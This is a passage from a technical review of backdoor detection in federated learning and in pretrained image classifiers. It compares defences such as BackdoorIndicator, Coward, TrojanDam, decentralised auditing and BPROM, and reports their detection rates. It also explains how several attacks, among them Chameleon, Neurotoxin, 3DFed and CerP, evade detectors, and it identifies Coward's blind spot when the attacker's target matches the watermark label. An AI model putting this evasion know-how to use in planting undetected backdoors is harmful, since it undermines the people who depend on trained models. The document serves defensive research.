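| Pixel pattern | 99.2% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 81.6% | 91.2% |
| Blended noise | 83.9% | 88.8% | 78.4% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| Edge case | 73.2% | 65.2% | 81.6% | 77.6% | 74.4% |
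| Natural feature | 86.4% | 74.8% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 74.3% |
| Average | 85.7% | 80.7% | 80.5% | 73.0% | 80.0% |

The false positive rate in these 16 tests was between 15.0% and 25.0%, so the detector flagged malicious clients far more often than honest ones in every test, though the signal was weaker for some backdoors.

The pixel pattern is the easiest trigger to detect with every training method. This would make sense if backdoors were missed because they resemble ordinary photographs, since the natural-feature and edge-case backdoors use real photographs and the pixel pattern is artificial. Blended noise fits this explanation less well, because it is just as artificial as the pixel pattern but the detector catches it about 11 percentage points less often.

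The training method affects detection about as much as the trigger does. Across all 48 settings, the average TPR ranges from 64.0% for edge cases to 85.3% for pixel patterns when grouped by trigger, and from 60.1% for Chameleon to 81.2% for ordinary training when grouped by training method. With the pixel pattern from round 1,200, switching from ordinary training to Chameleon lowers the TPR from 99.2% to 81.6%.

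The way an attacker trains can change how the network represents a triggered truck and how much of the planted task remains after training, but not whether the truck looks like a bird. This is a problem for the premise as Li and Dai state it, because a server can't tell from a trigger's appearance whether the detector will catch it.

The TPR fell to 53.0% when the attacker anticipated the detector and used the pixel pattern. When the server also limited the size of each update (norm clipping), the TPR recovered to 75.3% and attack success fell from 39.1% to 9.9%.

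### Early attacks and weak backdoors

The two lowest detection rates both come from Chameleon attacks that began in round 400. The same attacks were much easier to catch later:

| Chameleon attack | From round 400 | From round 800 | From round 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural feature | 16.8% | 59.6% | 64.0% |
| Edge case | 28.0% | 56.0% | 77.6% |

The trigger, the training method and the source of the indicator images are the same in all three columns. So if feature mismatch caused the low rates in round 400, the mismatch must have been within the half-trained network and must have shrunk as training went on. That is possible, because a network's features change a great deal early in training. But the client's own training also changes a half-trained model more than one trained for longer, and this could erase the planted task without any mismatch.

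Training stage doesn't explain all the variation in detection rates, which range from 64.0% to 99.2% even among attacks from round 1,200. For one attack, which used PGD and the natural feature, the pattern reversed, and the detector caught 90.8% of malicious updates from round 400 but only 74.8% from round 1,200.

Some backdoors might also be missed because they are weak and leave little to detect. The Chameleon backdoor with the natural feature succeeded only 20.6% of the time without a defence when the attack began in round 400. But a backdoor's strength is a poor predictor of whether the detector will catch it. Across the 48 settings, the correlation between undefended attack success and TPR is about 0.34, and it drops to about 0.12 without the two lowest detection rates. For example, a Chameleon attack with blended noise succeeded 87.0% of the time without a defence, yet the detector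 caught only 53.2% of its updates.

### More classes, different rankings

Detection was better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. For the 12 attacks that Li and Dai ran on both datasets, TPR averaged 90.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.9% on CIFAR-10 from round 1,200. Backdoors planted with ordinary training were the easiest to detect on CIFAR-10 but the hardest on CIFAR-100, where their TPR averaged 80.7%. For PGD with the three triggers used on both datasets, TPR averaged 82.7% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CIFAR-100.

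The number of classes may not be the cause, because the server also uses a lower threshold on CIFAR-100 to compensate for the weaker coexistence effect there. The EMNIST results also raise doubt. Failed backdoors still scored about 10% on EMNIST, which suggests it had ten classes in these tests, yet the detector caught at least as large a share of malicious updates there as on CIFAR-100.

The malicious learning rate has a smaller effect. With the pixel pattern and ordinary training, raising it lowered the TPR by at most 15 points on either CIFAR dataset. That drop is too small to explain the lowest TPRs in the main comparison, and all the attacks there seem to have used the same learning rate.

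Uneven client data can also cause backdoors to be missed. When Li and colleagues kept the attack the same but made the CIFAR-100 data more uneven by lowering α from 0.9 to 0.3, the true positive rate fell from 95% to 76%, and attack success rose from 1.3% to 46.8%. Li and Dai found no comparable decline in detection on this dataset.

Detection was also less reliable when attackers planted different backdoors. On CIFAR-10, with 70% of clients malicious, Li and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 99.4% when all attackers planted the same backdoor and 81.3% when they planted different ones. Competing backdoors may cause the shared model to spread the indicator images across several classes, so that no single label reaches the threshold.

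### Neurotoxin on three datasets

Li and colleagues also compared the four training methods on three main tasks, using a blended-noise trigger and a learning rate half that of the honest clients. Each cell shows BackdoorIndicator's TPR and FPR.

| Main task | Ordinary training | PGD | Neurotoxin | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% / 34.7% | 92.0% / 34.1% | 52.5% / 31.7% | 87.0% / 33.8% |
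| CIFAR-100 | 91.0% / 45.3% | 88.0% / 45.7% | 96.0% / 46.9% | 98.5% / 47.5% |
| EMNIST | 88.3% / 45.7% | 88.5% / 46.0% | 88.6% / 45.3% | 91.5% / 51.7% |

Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10 is the clear exception. It differs from ordinary training by about 40 points, far more than the usual variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, however, the detector caught nearly all of Neurotoxin's updates.

Part of that improvement comes from flagging more clients, both honest and malicious, since the FPR rose from 31.7% to 46.9%. But the TPR rose much more, so the detector also got better at distinguishing malicious clients from honest ones.

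Both CIFAR tasks used handwritten characters as indicator images and the same type of trigger. The difference between noise and handwriting can't explain the misses on CIFAR-10 by itself, because it was also present on CIFAR-100. If feature mismatch caused the misses, it would have to depend on how each trained network represents noise and handwriting.

Neurotoxin plants its backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change. The TrojanDam paper suggests that OOD images also rely on little-used parts of the network, so Neurotoxin might preserve the indicator task especially well. This idea fits the CIFAR-100 result but not the CIFAR-10 result.

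Chameleon can be harder to catch than Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10. With the same type of trigger from round 1,200, Li and Dai caught 68.8% of Chameleon's updates and 78.4% of Neurotoxin's. Their client data were probably more uneven, and they used CIFAR-100 photographs as indicator images.

Changing the indicator images could test whether feature mismatch causes the misses. Photographs or noise might work better than handwritten characters if the triggered inputs lie too far from the characters in feature space. Both papers tried different images, but only against backdoors that the detector already catches, and the TPR never fell below 90%. Repeating the Neurotoxin test on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of indicator images would be more informative, especially if the experimenters also measured how far the triggered inputs lay from each kind in feature space.

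### Lower detection rates in MARS

*MARS* reports much worse results for two other attacks, CerP and 3DFed, which make malicious updates look more like honest ones. Model replacement, an early attack, instead enlarges the malicious update. *MARS* simulates 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and each round includes 20 clients, four of them malicious. The main task is CIFAR-10 at α = 0.9.

| Attack | Indicator images | TPR | FPR | Attack success | Composite score |
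|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | Traffic signs | 97.5% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 93.4 |
| Model replacement | CIFAR-100 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.3% | 91.3 |
| CerP | Traffic signs | 37.5% | 0.6% | 71.9% | 62.5 |
| CerP | CIFAR-100 | 47.5% | 0.6% | 72.0% | 65.0 |
| 3DFed | Traffic signs | 0.0% | 53.8% | 96.7% | 33.3 |
| 3DFed | CIFAR-100 | 0.0% | 17.5% | 97.9% | 42.2 |

The composite score is the plain average of four percentages:

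$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{main-task accuracy} + (100 - \text{attack success}) + \text{TPR} + (100 - \text{FPR})}{4}$$

This average can be well above zero even when the detector fails completely. Against 3DFed, BackdoorIndicator with CIFAR-100 images scores 42.2 without catching a single malicious update, because the model still classifies ordinary images well and the server accepts most honest clients. Plain averaging with no detector scores 46.9 against the same attack. A perfect detector would score only about 94, because main-task accuracy is about 85% and attack success stays near 10% even for a clean model. The score of 62.5 against CerP is therefore closer to the score with no defence than to that of a perfect detector.

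Each test apparently covered only 40 malicious updates. If so, the detector caught 15 of CerP's updates with traffic signs and 19 with CIFAR-100 photographs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Conflicting results for 3DFed

Li and Dai report that their detector caught 98.3% of 3DFed's updates, while *MARS* reports that it caught none. Both papers tested it on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images as indicators, and 20% of the clients in each round were malicious. However, the data was distributed differently among clients, with α at 0.2 by default in one paper and 0.9 in the other.

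The results for FoolsGold suggest that the two papers did not test equivalent attacks. Li and Dai report that FoolsGold flagged 99.1% of 3DFed's updates, but in *MARS* it flagged only 30.0% at α = 0.2. The attack was also stronger in *MARS*, where it succeeded 97.4% of the time without a defence, compared with 78.6% in Li and Dai's paper. Because FoolsGold and BackdoorIndicator both did much worse in *MARS*, the two papers probably implemented or tuned 3DFed differently, although a problem with either version of BackdoorIndicator is still possible.

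Feature mismatch alone would not explain a TPR of zero. If a backdoor only failed to refresh the planted task, the detector should flag malicious clients about as often as honest ones, which at an FPR of 17.5% means about seven of 40 malicious updates. Either something about 3DFed's updates must have made them look less suspicious than honest ones, or the backdoored shared model must have made honest clients look more suspicious.

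*MARS* offers a different hypothesis, that BackdoorIndicator works only when attackers train without constraints on their updates. Some constraints may defeat the detector, but the results for PGD show that not all do. PGD constrains the attacker's updates, yet Li and Dai detected all of them on CIFAR-100, and Li and colleagues detected 92.0% on CIFAR-10.

### The reply that stealthy triggers are still OOD

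Li and Dai had anticipated objections based on CerP and a similar attack, though they tested neither. They replied that such attacks exploit the weakness of methods that compare updates, but that the triggered inputs "are still OOD samples" relative to the target class, so training on them should preserve the indicator task and lead to detection.

The CerP results in *MARS* count against this prediction. BackdoorIndicator caught fewer than half of the malicious updates, while Multi-Krum and FLAME, which do compare updates, caught all of them. FLAME also rejected 31.25% of honest updates, but it kept attack success at about 10%. The triggered inputs may still have been OOD, since *MARS* did not examine their features, but the result shows that being OOD does not guarantee detection.

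The method that *MARS* proposes looks for backdoors inside the returned models and doesn't need an indicator task. It works in four steps:

1. For each neuron, it estimates how strongly a change in the input can change the neuron's output. The reasoning is that a backdoor has to turn a small trigger into a different prediction.
2. It collects the highest 5% of these values from each layer into one list per client.
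3. It divides the lists into two clusters, using the Wasserstein distance, which compares the overall distribution of values and ignores their order.
4. If the clusters are very similar, it accepts every client. Otherwise, it rejects the cluster with the larger values.

On CIFAR-10, *MARS* reports that this method caught every malicious update from all three attacks without rejecting an honest client. But against attackers who had prepared for it, the method sometimes accepted every malicious update and rejected nearly all the honest ones. Keeping the larger cluster instead solved the problem in the tests, but that rule relies on most clients being honest.

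### How close a backdoor is to the main task

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, offer a more general way to think about backdoors that resemble ordinary behaviour. They treat a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. The *backdoor distance* is the largest difference that any function h, with values between 0 and 1, can reveal between the main task P and the backdoor task B:

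$$d(P,B) = \sup_h \bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[h(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_B[h(x,y)]\bigr)$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over the pairs in a task. The distance is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they share no pairs. Suppose triggered images labelled "bird" make up 10% of the backdoor task and never occur in the main task, while the remaining 90% has the same mix as the main task. The distance is then 0.1. If those pairs made up 4% of the main task, the distance would be 0.06.

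Tang and colleagues report evidence that backdoors at a greater distance are easier to detect, both from theory and from experiments with four datasets and six detection methods. Their work predates BackdoorIndicator and does not concern federated learning, but it suggests why a detector might do better against artificial patterns than against natural features.

Backdoor distance can't explain all of BackdoorIndicator's misses. It depends on the inputs and labels in the backdoor task, not on how the model is trained. Two attackers with the same triggered images, labels and share of poisoned data have the same backdoor distance even if one uses ordinary training and the other uses Chameleon, but the detector's results for them differ considerably. The distance also compares the backdoor only with the main task. Feature mismatch depends on how the backdoor relates to the indicator task, so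 a backdoor could be far from the main task and still escape detection.

### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that no detector can separate triggers from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify other images with hats as cats. They also point out that some triggers work without any tampering with the training data. For example, adding antlers to an animal in a CIFAR-10 image makes a model more likely to call it a deer.

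The hat example challenges BackdoorIndicator's premise. A cat in a hat is still a cat, so the training images that create the backdoor are not clearly OOD relative to the target class. Only the later images, such as a dog in a hat, are clearly OOD. Li and Dai's tests include a natural-feature backdoor, but it is trained on mislabelled photographs of cars, so the tests don't show how the detector would handle a backdoor learned from correctly labelled images.

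Khaddaj and colleagues studied how to detect poisoned examples in a training set, which a federated server never sees. But the difficulty also applies to client updates. If the cats in an honest client's images often wear hats, its model may learn the same association between hats and cats as an attacker's model. The two models could even be identical, in which case no test of the models could show which client had planted the association on purpose.

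Detection is still possible under their argument, but every method needs an assumption, and that assumption determines which backdoors the method will miss. One assumption they discuss is that poisoned and ordinary examples form separate groups in a network's internal representation. BackdoorIndicator relies on a similar assumption and also needs the backdoor's inputs to overlap with the indicator images.

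Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as the improvement in the model's output on examples with that feature when the training set contains one more such example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Let g_φ(k) be the average output on examples with feature φ when k training examples contain it. To illustrate this, a red square was added to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and 100,000 models were trained on random halves of the data. The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature has the advantage of being tied to the attack's success, because any stronger feature would itself make a more effective trigger. But measuring a feature's strength requires access to the training examples, which the server doesn't have in federated learning.

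## Reversing the signal: a watermark that backdoors erase

BackdoorIndicator's false alarms come largely from honest clients' models that put most unfamiliar images into one class. Li and colleagues' detector, Coward, reverses the test, so that a high score indicates an honest client. It uses the collision effect, in which a later backdoor damages an earlier one with a different target class. The server plants its own backdoor, called a *watermark*, and rejects any client whose training erases it.

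### Planting the watermark

The server starts with a set of OOD images (1,000 by default) and gives each image class one main-task label. For example, with handwritten digits and a CIFAR-10 model, every 0 gets label 0 (airplane) and every 8 gets label 8 (ship). This *base mapping* stays the same throughout training. Because similar images share a label, the model can learn a rule, which it can't do with BackdoorIndicator's random labels.

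Detection hardly depends on which label each class gets. When Li and colleagues shifted the whole mapping by several classes, the TPR stayed at 99.5% or above and the FPR at 3.0% or below. The mapping can be strictly one-to-one only if both datasets have the same number of classes, so a server that uses CIFAR-100 images for a ten-class task needs a looser mapping.

The server then samples 20% of the images, adds a trigger to them and gives them all the same watermark label m. The default trigger is WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and the default label is 8. If π(y) is the base label for OOD class y, and p_c(x) is the probability that the model gives to class c for image x, the two parts of the task have the losses

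$$L_{\text{base}} = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} -\log p_{\pi(y)}(x), \qquad L_{\text{wm}} = \sum_{x\in D_w} -\log p_m(x)$$

Here D_p is the set of plain images and D_w the set of warped ones. Each sampled image appears in both sets. For example, the model should label a handwritten 3 as class 3 when it is plain and as a ship when it is warped. The model can only get both right by responding to the warp.

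The server minimises the sum of these losses and the same distance penalty that BackdoorIndicator uses:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{base}} + L_{\text{wm}} + \lambda\,\lVert w - w_t\rVert_2$$

By default, this takes only 5 iterations per round. The server swaps the batch normalization statistics before the broadcast and again before the test, as in BackdoorIndicator.

### Reading the watermark

For each returned model, the server measures the *watermark accuracy*, the share of warped images that the model assigns to the watermark label. It accepts the client if this share is above 5%. With 200 warped images, a model passes if it classifies at least 11 as ships.

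This threshold is low. A CIFAR-10 model that had forgotten the watermark and spread the images evenly over the ten classes would still score 10% and pass. To fail, the model would also need something to push the images away from the watermark label, as a backdoor with another target class does. On CIFAR-100, an even spread gives only 1%, so a client that only forgets the watermark would fail.

### Why bias does less harm

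Let r be the share of warped images on which the watermark still works, and q the share of the others that the model happens to assign to the watermark label. The watermark accuracy is then

$$a = r + (1-r)\,q$$

If an honest model is biased towards the watermark label, q is close to 1 and the client passes easily. If it is biased towards another class, q is close to 0 and the accuracy is about r. For example, if the watermark still works on 60% of the images, even the worst bias leaves the client's accuracy at 60%, far above the threshold, whereas bias could trigger the alarm in BackdoorIndicator.

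The trigger also helps, because the test depends on how the model responds to the warp, as well as how it treats handwriting in general. Li and colleagues illustrate this with several honest clients at α = 0.3. One client's model put almost all plain characters into two classes but still favoured class 8 for the warped ones.

Bias still causes false alarms when an honest client's training has almost erased the watermark and its model favours some other class. Li and colleagues attribute most false alarms to clients with very skewed data, which forget more of the watermark than the rest. Their threshold test on CIFAR-10 shows how many honest clients come close:

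| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 100.0% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 100.0% | 8.6% |
| 15% | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 100.0% | 13.9% |

The watermark was already weak in about one in seven honest updates, with accuracy below 20%. Nearly all malicious updates were below 1%, so the server could lower the threshold somewhat if false alarms are a serious problem.

Planting the task more weakly reduced false alarms in BackdoorIndicator but increases them in Coward, where honest clients must preserve the task. Cutting the planting from 5 training iterations to 1 raised the FPR from 3.3% to 11.6%. With only 200 planting images (40 of them watermarked) instead of 1,000, the FPR was 23.7%.

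### How well Coward detects backdoors

Li and colleagues tested Coward with 100 clients, ten taking part in each round, and one attacker who attacked for 200 rounds, starting in round 1,000. In the main comparison, the attacker used a pixel pattern, ordinary training and the same learning rate as the honest clients. Each cell shows the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR).

| Main task | α = 0.9 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.3 |
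|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% / 3.9% | 99.0% / 9.2% | 99.0% / 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.0% / 2.9% | 100.0% / 4.3% | 98.0% / 8.6% |
| EMNIST | 98.0% / 1.6% | 98.0% / 1.6% | 98.0% / 8.3% |

Coward raises more false alarms as the data become more uneven, but its highest false-positive rate is still less than half of BackdoorIndicator's lowest in the same nine tests. Small differences between these rates mean little, because what appears to be the default CIFAR-10 setting produced rates from 2.4% to 7.3% in different tests.

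If only one client in 100 is malicious, about 20% of the clients Coward flags on CIFAR-10 would be malicious at α = 0.9, and about 9% at α = 0.3. This is clearly better than BackdoorIndicator's roughly 4%, but most flagged clients would still be honest.

Coward is also less sensitive to the choice of OOD images. With random noise as the OOD images and CIFAR-10 as the main task, its FPR was 12.7%, compared with 57.4% for BackdoorIndicator. Across the other choices of images and main tasks, Coward's FPR never exceeded 7.3%.

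Coward also faced the harder attacks with a blended-noise trigger and a low malicious learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training method | Coward TPR / FPR | Attack success with Coward | Attack success with BackdoorIndicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% / 3.3% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| PGD | 97.5% / 4.2% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Neurotoxin | 99.5% / 7.8% | 4.1% | 79.1% |
| Chameleon | 94.5% / 9.1% | 26.1% | 8.4% |

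Coward caught nearly all of the Neurotoxin updates, while BackdoorIndicator had missed about half. This makes feature mismatch a less likely explanation for those misses. If the triggered images lay far from handwritten characters in feature space, training on them should have left Coward's watermark intact, and Coward should have missed the updates too. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the warp may move the characters to a different part of feature space.

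With Chameleon, Coward missed 11 of the 200 malicious updates and BackdoorIndicator missed 26, yet the backdoor worked better against Coward. This could be because Coward's misses came nearer the end, leaving honest training less time to weaken the backdoor. On the other two datasets, Coward caught at least 98.2% of malicious updates with each of the four training methods, and its FPR was at most 9.4%.

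Another test paired six watermark triggers with three kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10. The TPR was at least 96.5%, and the highest FPR was 17.3%, against a natural-feature backdoor. The collision therefore doesn't require the watermark and the backdoor to look alike.

Like BackdoorIndicator, Coward doesn't need an honest majority. It caught every malicious update when 30%, 50% or 70% of clients were malicious and shared a target class. When the attackers had different goals, the TPR was 98.7% at 30%, 98.5% at 50% and 86.2% at 70%. These figures contradict Li and colleagues' claim that the TPR stays above 99% in all tests with several attackers. At 70%, the attack success rate was 24.7%, still much lower than BackdoorIndicator's 66.7%.

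### When the backdoor and the watermark share a label

The theory behind Coward predicts that the server will accept a malicious update if the attacker's target class is the same as the watermark label, because the backdoor should then strengthen the watermark instead of erasing it.

The published experiments don't settle whether this happens. Li and colleagues tested different watermark labels on CIFAR-10 and write that they covered all possible values, but the attacker's target was always class 0 and the watermark label ran only from 1 to 9:

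| Watermark label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| FPR | 9.2% | 6.5% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 10.1% | 5.6% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 17.8% |

The only missing label is 0, the one for which the theory predicts failure. The main tests don't cover this case either, since they use class 0 for the attack and label 8 for the watermark. Some attackers may have targeted class 8 in the tests with different goals, but the paper doesn't list their targets, so the drop to 86.2% could come from the blind spot or from something else.

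The default label also has the lowest FPR of the nine in the table. The average is about 9.1%, so choosing the label at random would, on average, produce more false alarms than the main results suggest.

If the server picks one of ten labels at random and the attacker chooses a target independently, the two labels match one time in ten. With a TPR of 99% when they differ and close to zero when they match, the average would be about 89%. This average would obscure a serious problem, because Coward keeps the same label throughout training, so a client whose target matched it would escape detection in every round. With a hundred classes, a match is ten times less likely but just as harmful.

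In a related test, an attacker who kept guessing the watermark label lowered the true positive rate to 62.5%, but attack success in the shared model reached only 22.9%.

A server could change the watermark label regularly, an idea Li and colleagues leave to future work. A malicious client would then escape detection only in the rounds when the labels matched. Even that may be too often, since a few missed updates can plant a working backdoor. Remnants of earlier watermarks could also interfere with the new one and cause false alarms.

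Li and colleagues also suggest checking the plain OOD images and the watermarked ones separately, to use coexistence and collision together. If a client's backdoor targeted class 8, its model would probably classify the plain images as class 8 too, and the server could notice this. However, in one of their case studies, an honest client's model did the same because of its bias. Coward correctly accepted that client, but a server that rejected such models to catch backdoors targeting class 8 would have rejected it.

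Two watermarks with different labels might work better, because a single target class can't match both. The server would reject any client that erased either one. But this would add false alarms, and the watermarks might weaken each other. The label test would be worth running again with label 0 before adding a second watermark.

### Making the model resist backdoors

TrojanDam, a later method by Dai and colleagues, uses OOD data but does not try to detect attackers. Its premise is that a few malicious updates will always get past detection, and that their effects add up over a long attack. In one of the TrojanDam paper's tests, a backdoor reached 40% success against BackdoorIndicator before the detection rate stabilised.

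Before the server sends out the model, TrojanDam uses OOD data to train the redundant neurons, which honest clients rarely update. According to Dai and colleagues, these neurons then stay active during honest training, so the honest updates conflict with the backdoor and cancel much of it when the server averages the updates.

OOD images alone don't achieve this. In a test with one centrally trained CIFAR-10 model, only a mixture of OOD and main-task images activated many redundant neurons strongly. A federated server has no main-task images, so TrojanDam uses substitutes. Each round has five steps:

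1. The server adds fresh noise to 800 OOD images and gives them new random labels. These are the *flood data*.
2. It labels another 300 OOD images with the current model's own predictions. These *shadow data* stand in for main-task images.
3. It computes the training gradients with both sets together and with the shadow data alone. The parts of the network whose gradients differ most are those that OOD data affect and the main task hardly uses.
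4. It trains only these parts, which make up about 15% of the weights, and restores the main-task BN statistics before sending the model out.
5. When the clients return their updates, it shrinks any that are longer than the average length, then averages all of them.

The shadow data work because the model places an OOD image that it classifies as a dog near images of real dogs in feature space. The OOD prediction bias that causes problems for BackdoorIndicator is useful here.

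Dai and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.9, with one attacker starting in round 430. Twelve of the 14 attacks lasted 600 rounds, and the two with optimised triggers lasted 100. The table shows averages of the individual results. All three rows include a limit on the length of updates.

| Defence | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit only | 77.5% | 89.8% |
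| BackdoorIndicator | 33.1% | 89.7% |
| TrojanDam | 14.7% | 88.3% |

Twelve of the 14 attacks had lower success rates against TrojanDam than against BackdoorIndicator. The largest gap was for PFedBA, which optimises its trigger. Its success rate was 36.0% against TrojanDam and 96.6% against BackdoorIndicator. Attack success was also lower with TrojanDam when the malicious learning rate was high. In one such test at α = 0.5, it was 23.5%, compared with 80.4% for BackdoorIndicator. Dai and colleagues explain that strong malicious training gradually removes the indicator task, which leaves BackdoorIndicator with nothing to detect.

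TrojanDam somewhat reduces accuracy on the main task. Accuracy was 89.0% with 200 flood images, close to the 90.2% that the model reached with no attack, but fell to 86.7% with 800. More flood images also gave longer protection. A Neurotoxin backdoor first reached 35% success in round 588 with 200 images and in round 2,104 with 800. TrojanDam therefore delays such a backdoor but doesn't necessarily stop it, and it reduces accuracy even if nobody attacks.

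TrojanDam also depends more on the choice of images than the detectors do. A Chameleon backdoor's attack success rate was 22.6% with CIFAR-100 photographs as flood data, 55.7% with noise and 65.0% with handwritten characters. A server that knows little about its clients' data may not have suitable images.

False alarms never exclude an honest client from the average, but the server also never identifies the malicious clients. It therefore has no record to justify banning an attacker, who can keep taking part indefinitely. Dai and colleagues assume that at most half of the clients in a round are malicious, an assumption that BackdoorIndicator and Coward do not need.

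Even without a detector, TrojanDam isn't fully compatible with secure aggregation, because the server must know the length of each update to shrink the long ones. When an attacker sent very large updates, shrinking them reduced attack success from 52.5% to 18.9%, so a version that works with secure aggregation would need another way to limit update length.

### Auditing without a central server

Decentralised federated learning has no server to plant an indicator task. Each client, or *node*, exchanges models with a few neighbours and averages the ones it receives, so a backdoor can spread from node to node.

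Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, propose that some nodes test their neighbours' models with private inputs. They call this active auditing, but it is passive in the sense that Li and colleagues use, because the auditors don't change a model before others train it. Each auditor takes three measurements:

- It feeds the model random noise or artificial patterns and checks whether the predictions concentrate on one class.
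- It disturbs the model's internal representation of an input and measures how much the prediction changes.
- It runs 16 clean examples through the model and looks for a few neurons with extreme activity.

The score for the artificial inputs combines the highest class probability with the entropy H, which measures how evenly a prediction is spread over K classes:

$$\rho = \max_x \left[\,p_{\max}(x)\left(1 - \frac{H(x)}{\log K}\right)\right]$$

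A prediction spread evenly across the classes scores zero. If a ten-class model assigns 91% probability to one class and 1% to each of the others, the score is about 0.71.

Honest image classifiers often assign noise to one or a few classes, whereas Pan and Tang expect clean models to spread their predictions nearly evenly across classes. The auditor can partly correct for this by comparing neighbours with each other. For each measurement, the auditor divides a model's distance from the median by the typical distance among the audited neighbours. A bias shared by all the models then has no effect, but an unusual bias in one honest model still makes it look suspicious.

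The auditor adds the three normalised distances, Z₁ to Z₃, and converts them into a reward:

$$r = e^{-(Z_1 + Z_2 + Z_3)}$$

A running average of these rewards becomes the neighbour's trust score, which starts at 0.5. The auditor only uses models from neighbours with a score above 0.4. This threshold looks strict because the typical distance is a median, so about half of the neighbours have a Z of at least 1 on any one measurement. A neighbour with a Z of 1 on all three gets a reward of only 0.05, and repeated audits would push its trust score below the threshold. The experiments lasted just 15 rounds, and Pan and Tang report no TPR or FPR, so it is unclear how many honest neighbours the auditors would reject over a longer period.

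To save computation, only 20% of the nodes audit. Each of the others gives 50% of the weight in its average to its own model, 45% to neighbours that audit and 5% to its remaining neighbours. Pan and Tang place the auditors to reach as much of the network as possible. They tested this with 20 nodes, four of them auditors, on traffic signs and on sentences from medical abstracts. The table shows attack success when 30% of the nodes were malicious. In a hub network, a few nodes have many neighbours, and in a regular network all nodes have the same number.

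| Task and network | Plain averaging | FLAME on all honest nodes | Four auditors, random places | Four auditors, chosen places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, hubs | 59.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 4.1% |
| Traffic signs, regular | 72.6% | 13.7% | 11.1% | 5.0% |
| Medical text, hubs | 59.4% | 12.1% | 28.8% | 9.9% |
| Medical text, regular | 75.4% | 7.1% | 26.9% | 19.3% |

Four well-placed auditors did better than FLAME in three of the four cases. In the fourth, FLAME stopped more attacks, but its main-task accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 68.8% for auditing. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and some vary by more than seven points.

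Most nodes in this design have no check of their own, so they depend on honest auditors nearby. Each auditor also needs clean main-task examples and a neighbourhood in which fewer than half of the nodes are malicious, while BackdoorIndicator and Coward need neither. Pan and Tang acknowledge that when data differ extremely between clients, their method cannot reliably separate unusual benign models from malicious ones.

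## Testing a finished model with an unrelated task or unfamiliar inputs

People often download models that someone else trained from online collections, or pay to query them through a web service. Any backdoor in such a model is already in place, so an inspector can't plant a task beforehand and see how training affects that task. But the inspector can give the finished model a new task or unfamiliar inputs and check whether it responds as a clean model would.

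### Borrowing the model for a new task

*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents BPROM, a detector for models that the inspector can only query. It relies on *visual prompting*, which makes a trained image classifier do a different task without changing its weights. The inspector shrinks each image of the new task, surrounds it with a border of noise and sends the result to the model. The border is the same for every image, and the inspector adjusts it until the model's answers fit the new task as well as possible. With the right border, a classifier for ordinary photographs can recognise handwritten digits.

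Most of the tests use STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, as the new task. This task is not always unrelated, because STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, one of the two main datasets in the tests. It shares none with the other, GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

A backdoor should make a model harder to reuse for an unrelated task. In a clean model, each class has its own region of feature space, which borders only some of the others. A backdoor has to move triggered images from any class into the target class, so the target region ends up bordering all the others. This distorted layout fits the classes of a clean outside dataset poorly, so accuracy on the new task drops. Huang and colleagues call the misfit *class subspace inconsistency*. Consistent with this explanation, a CIFAR-10 model with one target class reached 32.9% accuracy on the new task, while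 models with two and three target classes reached 24.3% and 23.4%.

Like Coward, BPROM treats poor performance on an extra task as a sign of a backdoor. In BPROM, however, the backdoor is already in the model when the extra task is added, so the model never performs that task well.

Larger triggers and more poisoned training data increase the damage. The table shows accuracy on STL-10 for models with a backdoor whose trigger blends into the image.

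| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 model | GTSRB model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger of 4 × 4 pixels | 38.3% | 17.8% |
| Trigger of 8 × 8 pixels | 35.2% | 16.4% |
| Trigger of 16 × 16 pixels | 31.7% | 15.7% |
| 5% of training data poisoned | 53.0% | 24.9% |
| 10% poisoned | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| 20% poisoned | 39.9% | 22.2% |

These results include no clean models, so they don't show how much a weak backdoor lowers accuracy. Accuracy also ranges from 31.7% to 53.0% among the backdoored models on CIFAR-10, which would make it hard to choose a fixed cut-off.

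### Learning what a backdoored model looks like

BPROM therefore leaves the verdict to a *meta-classifier*, a second model that learns to tell clean classifiers from backdoored ones. An inspection goes as follows:

1. The inspector takes a small set of clean images from the main task and trains about 20 reference models on them, half with a backdoor and half without.
2. For each reference model, the inspector finds the border that works best on STL-10.
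3. The inspector shows every reference model the same bordered test images and records the probabilities it gives to each class. A random forest, which takes a vote among 10,000 decision trees, learns from these records which models have a backdoor.
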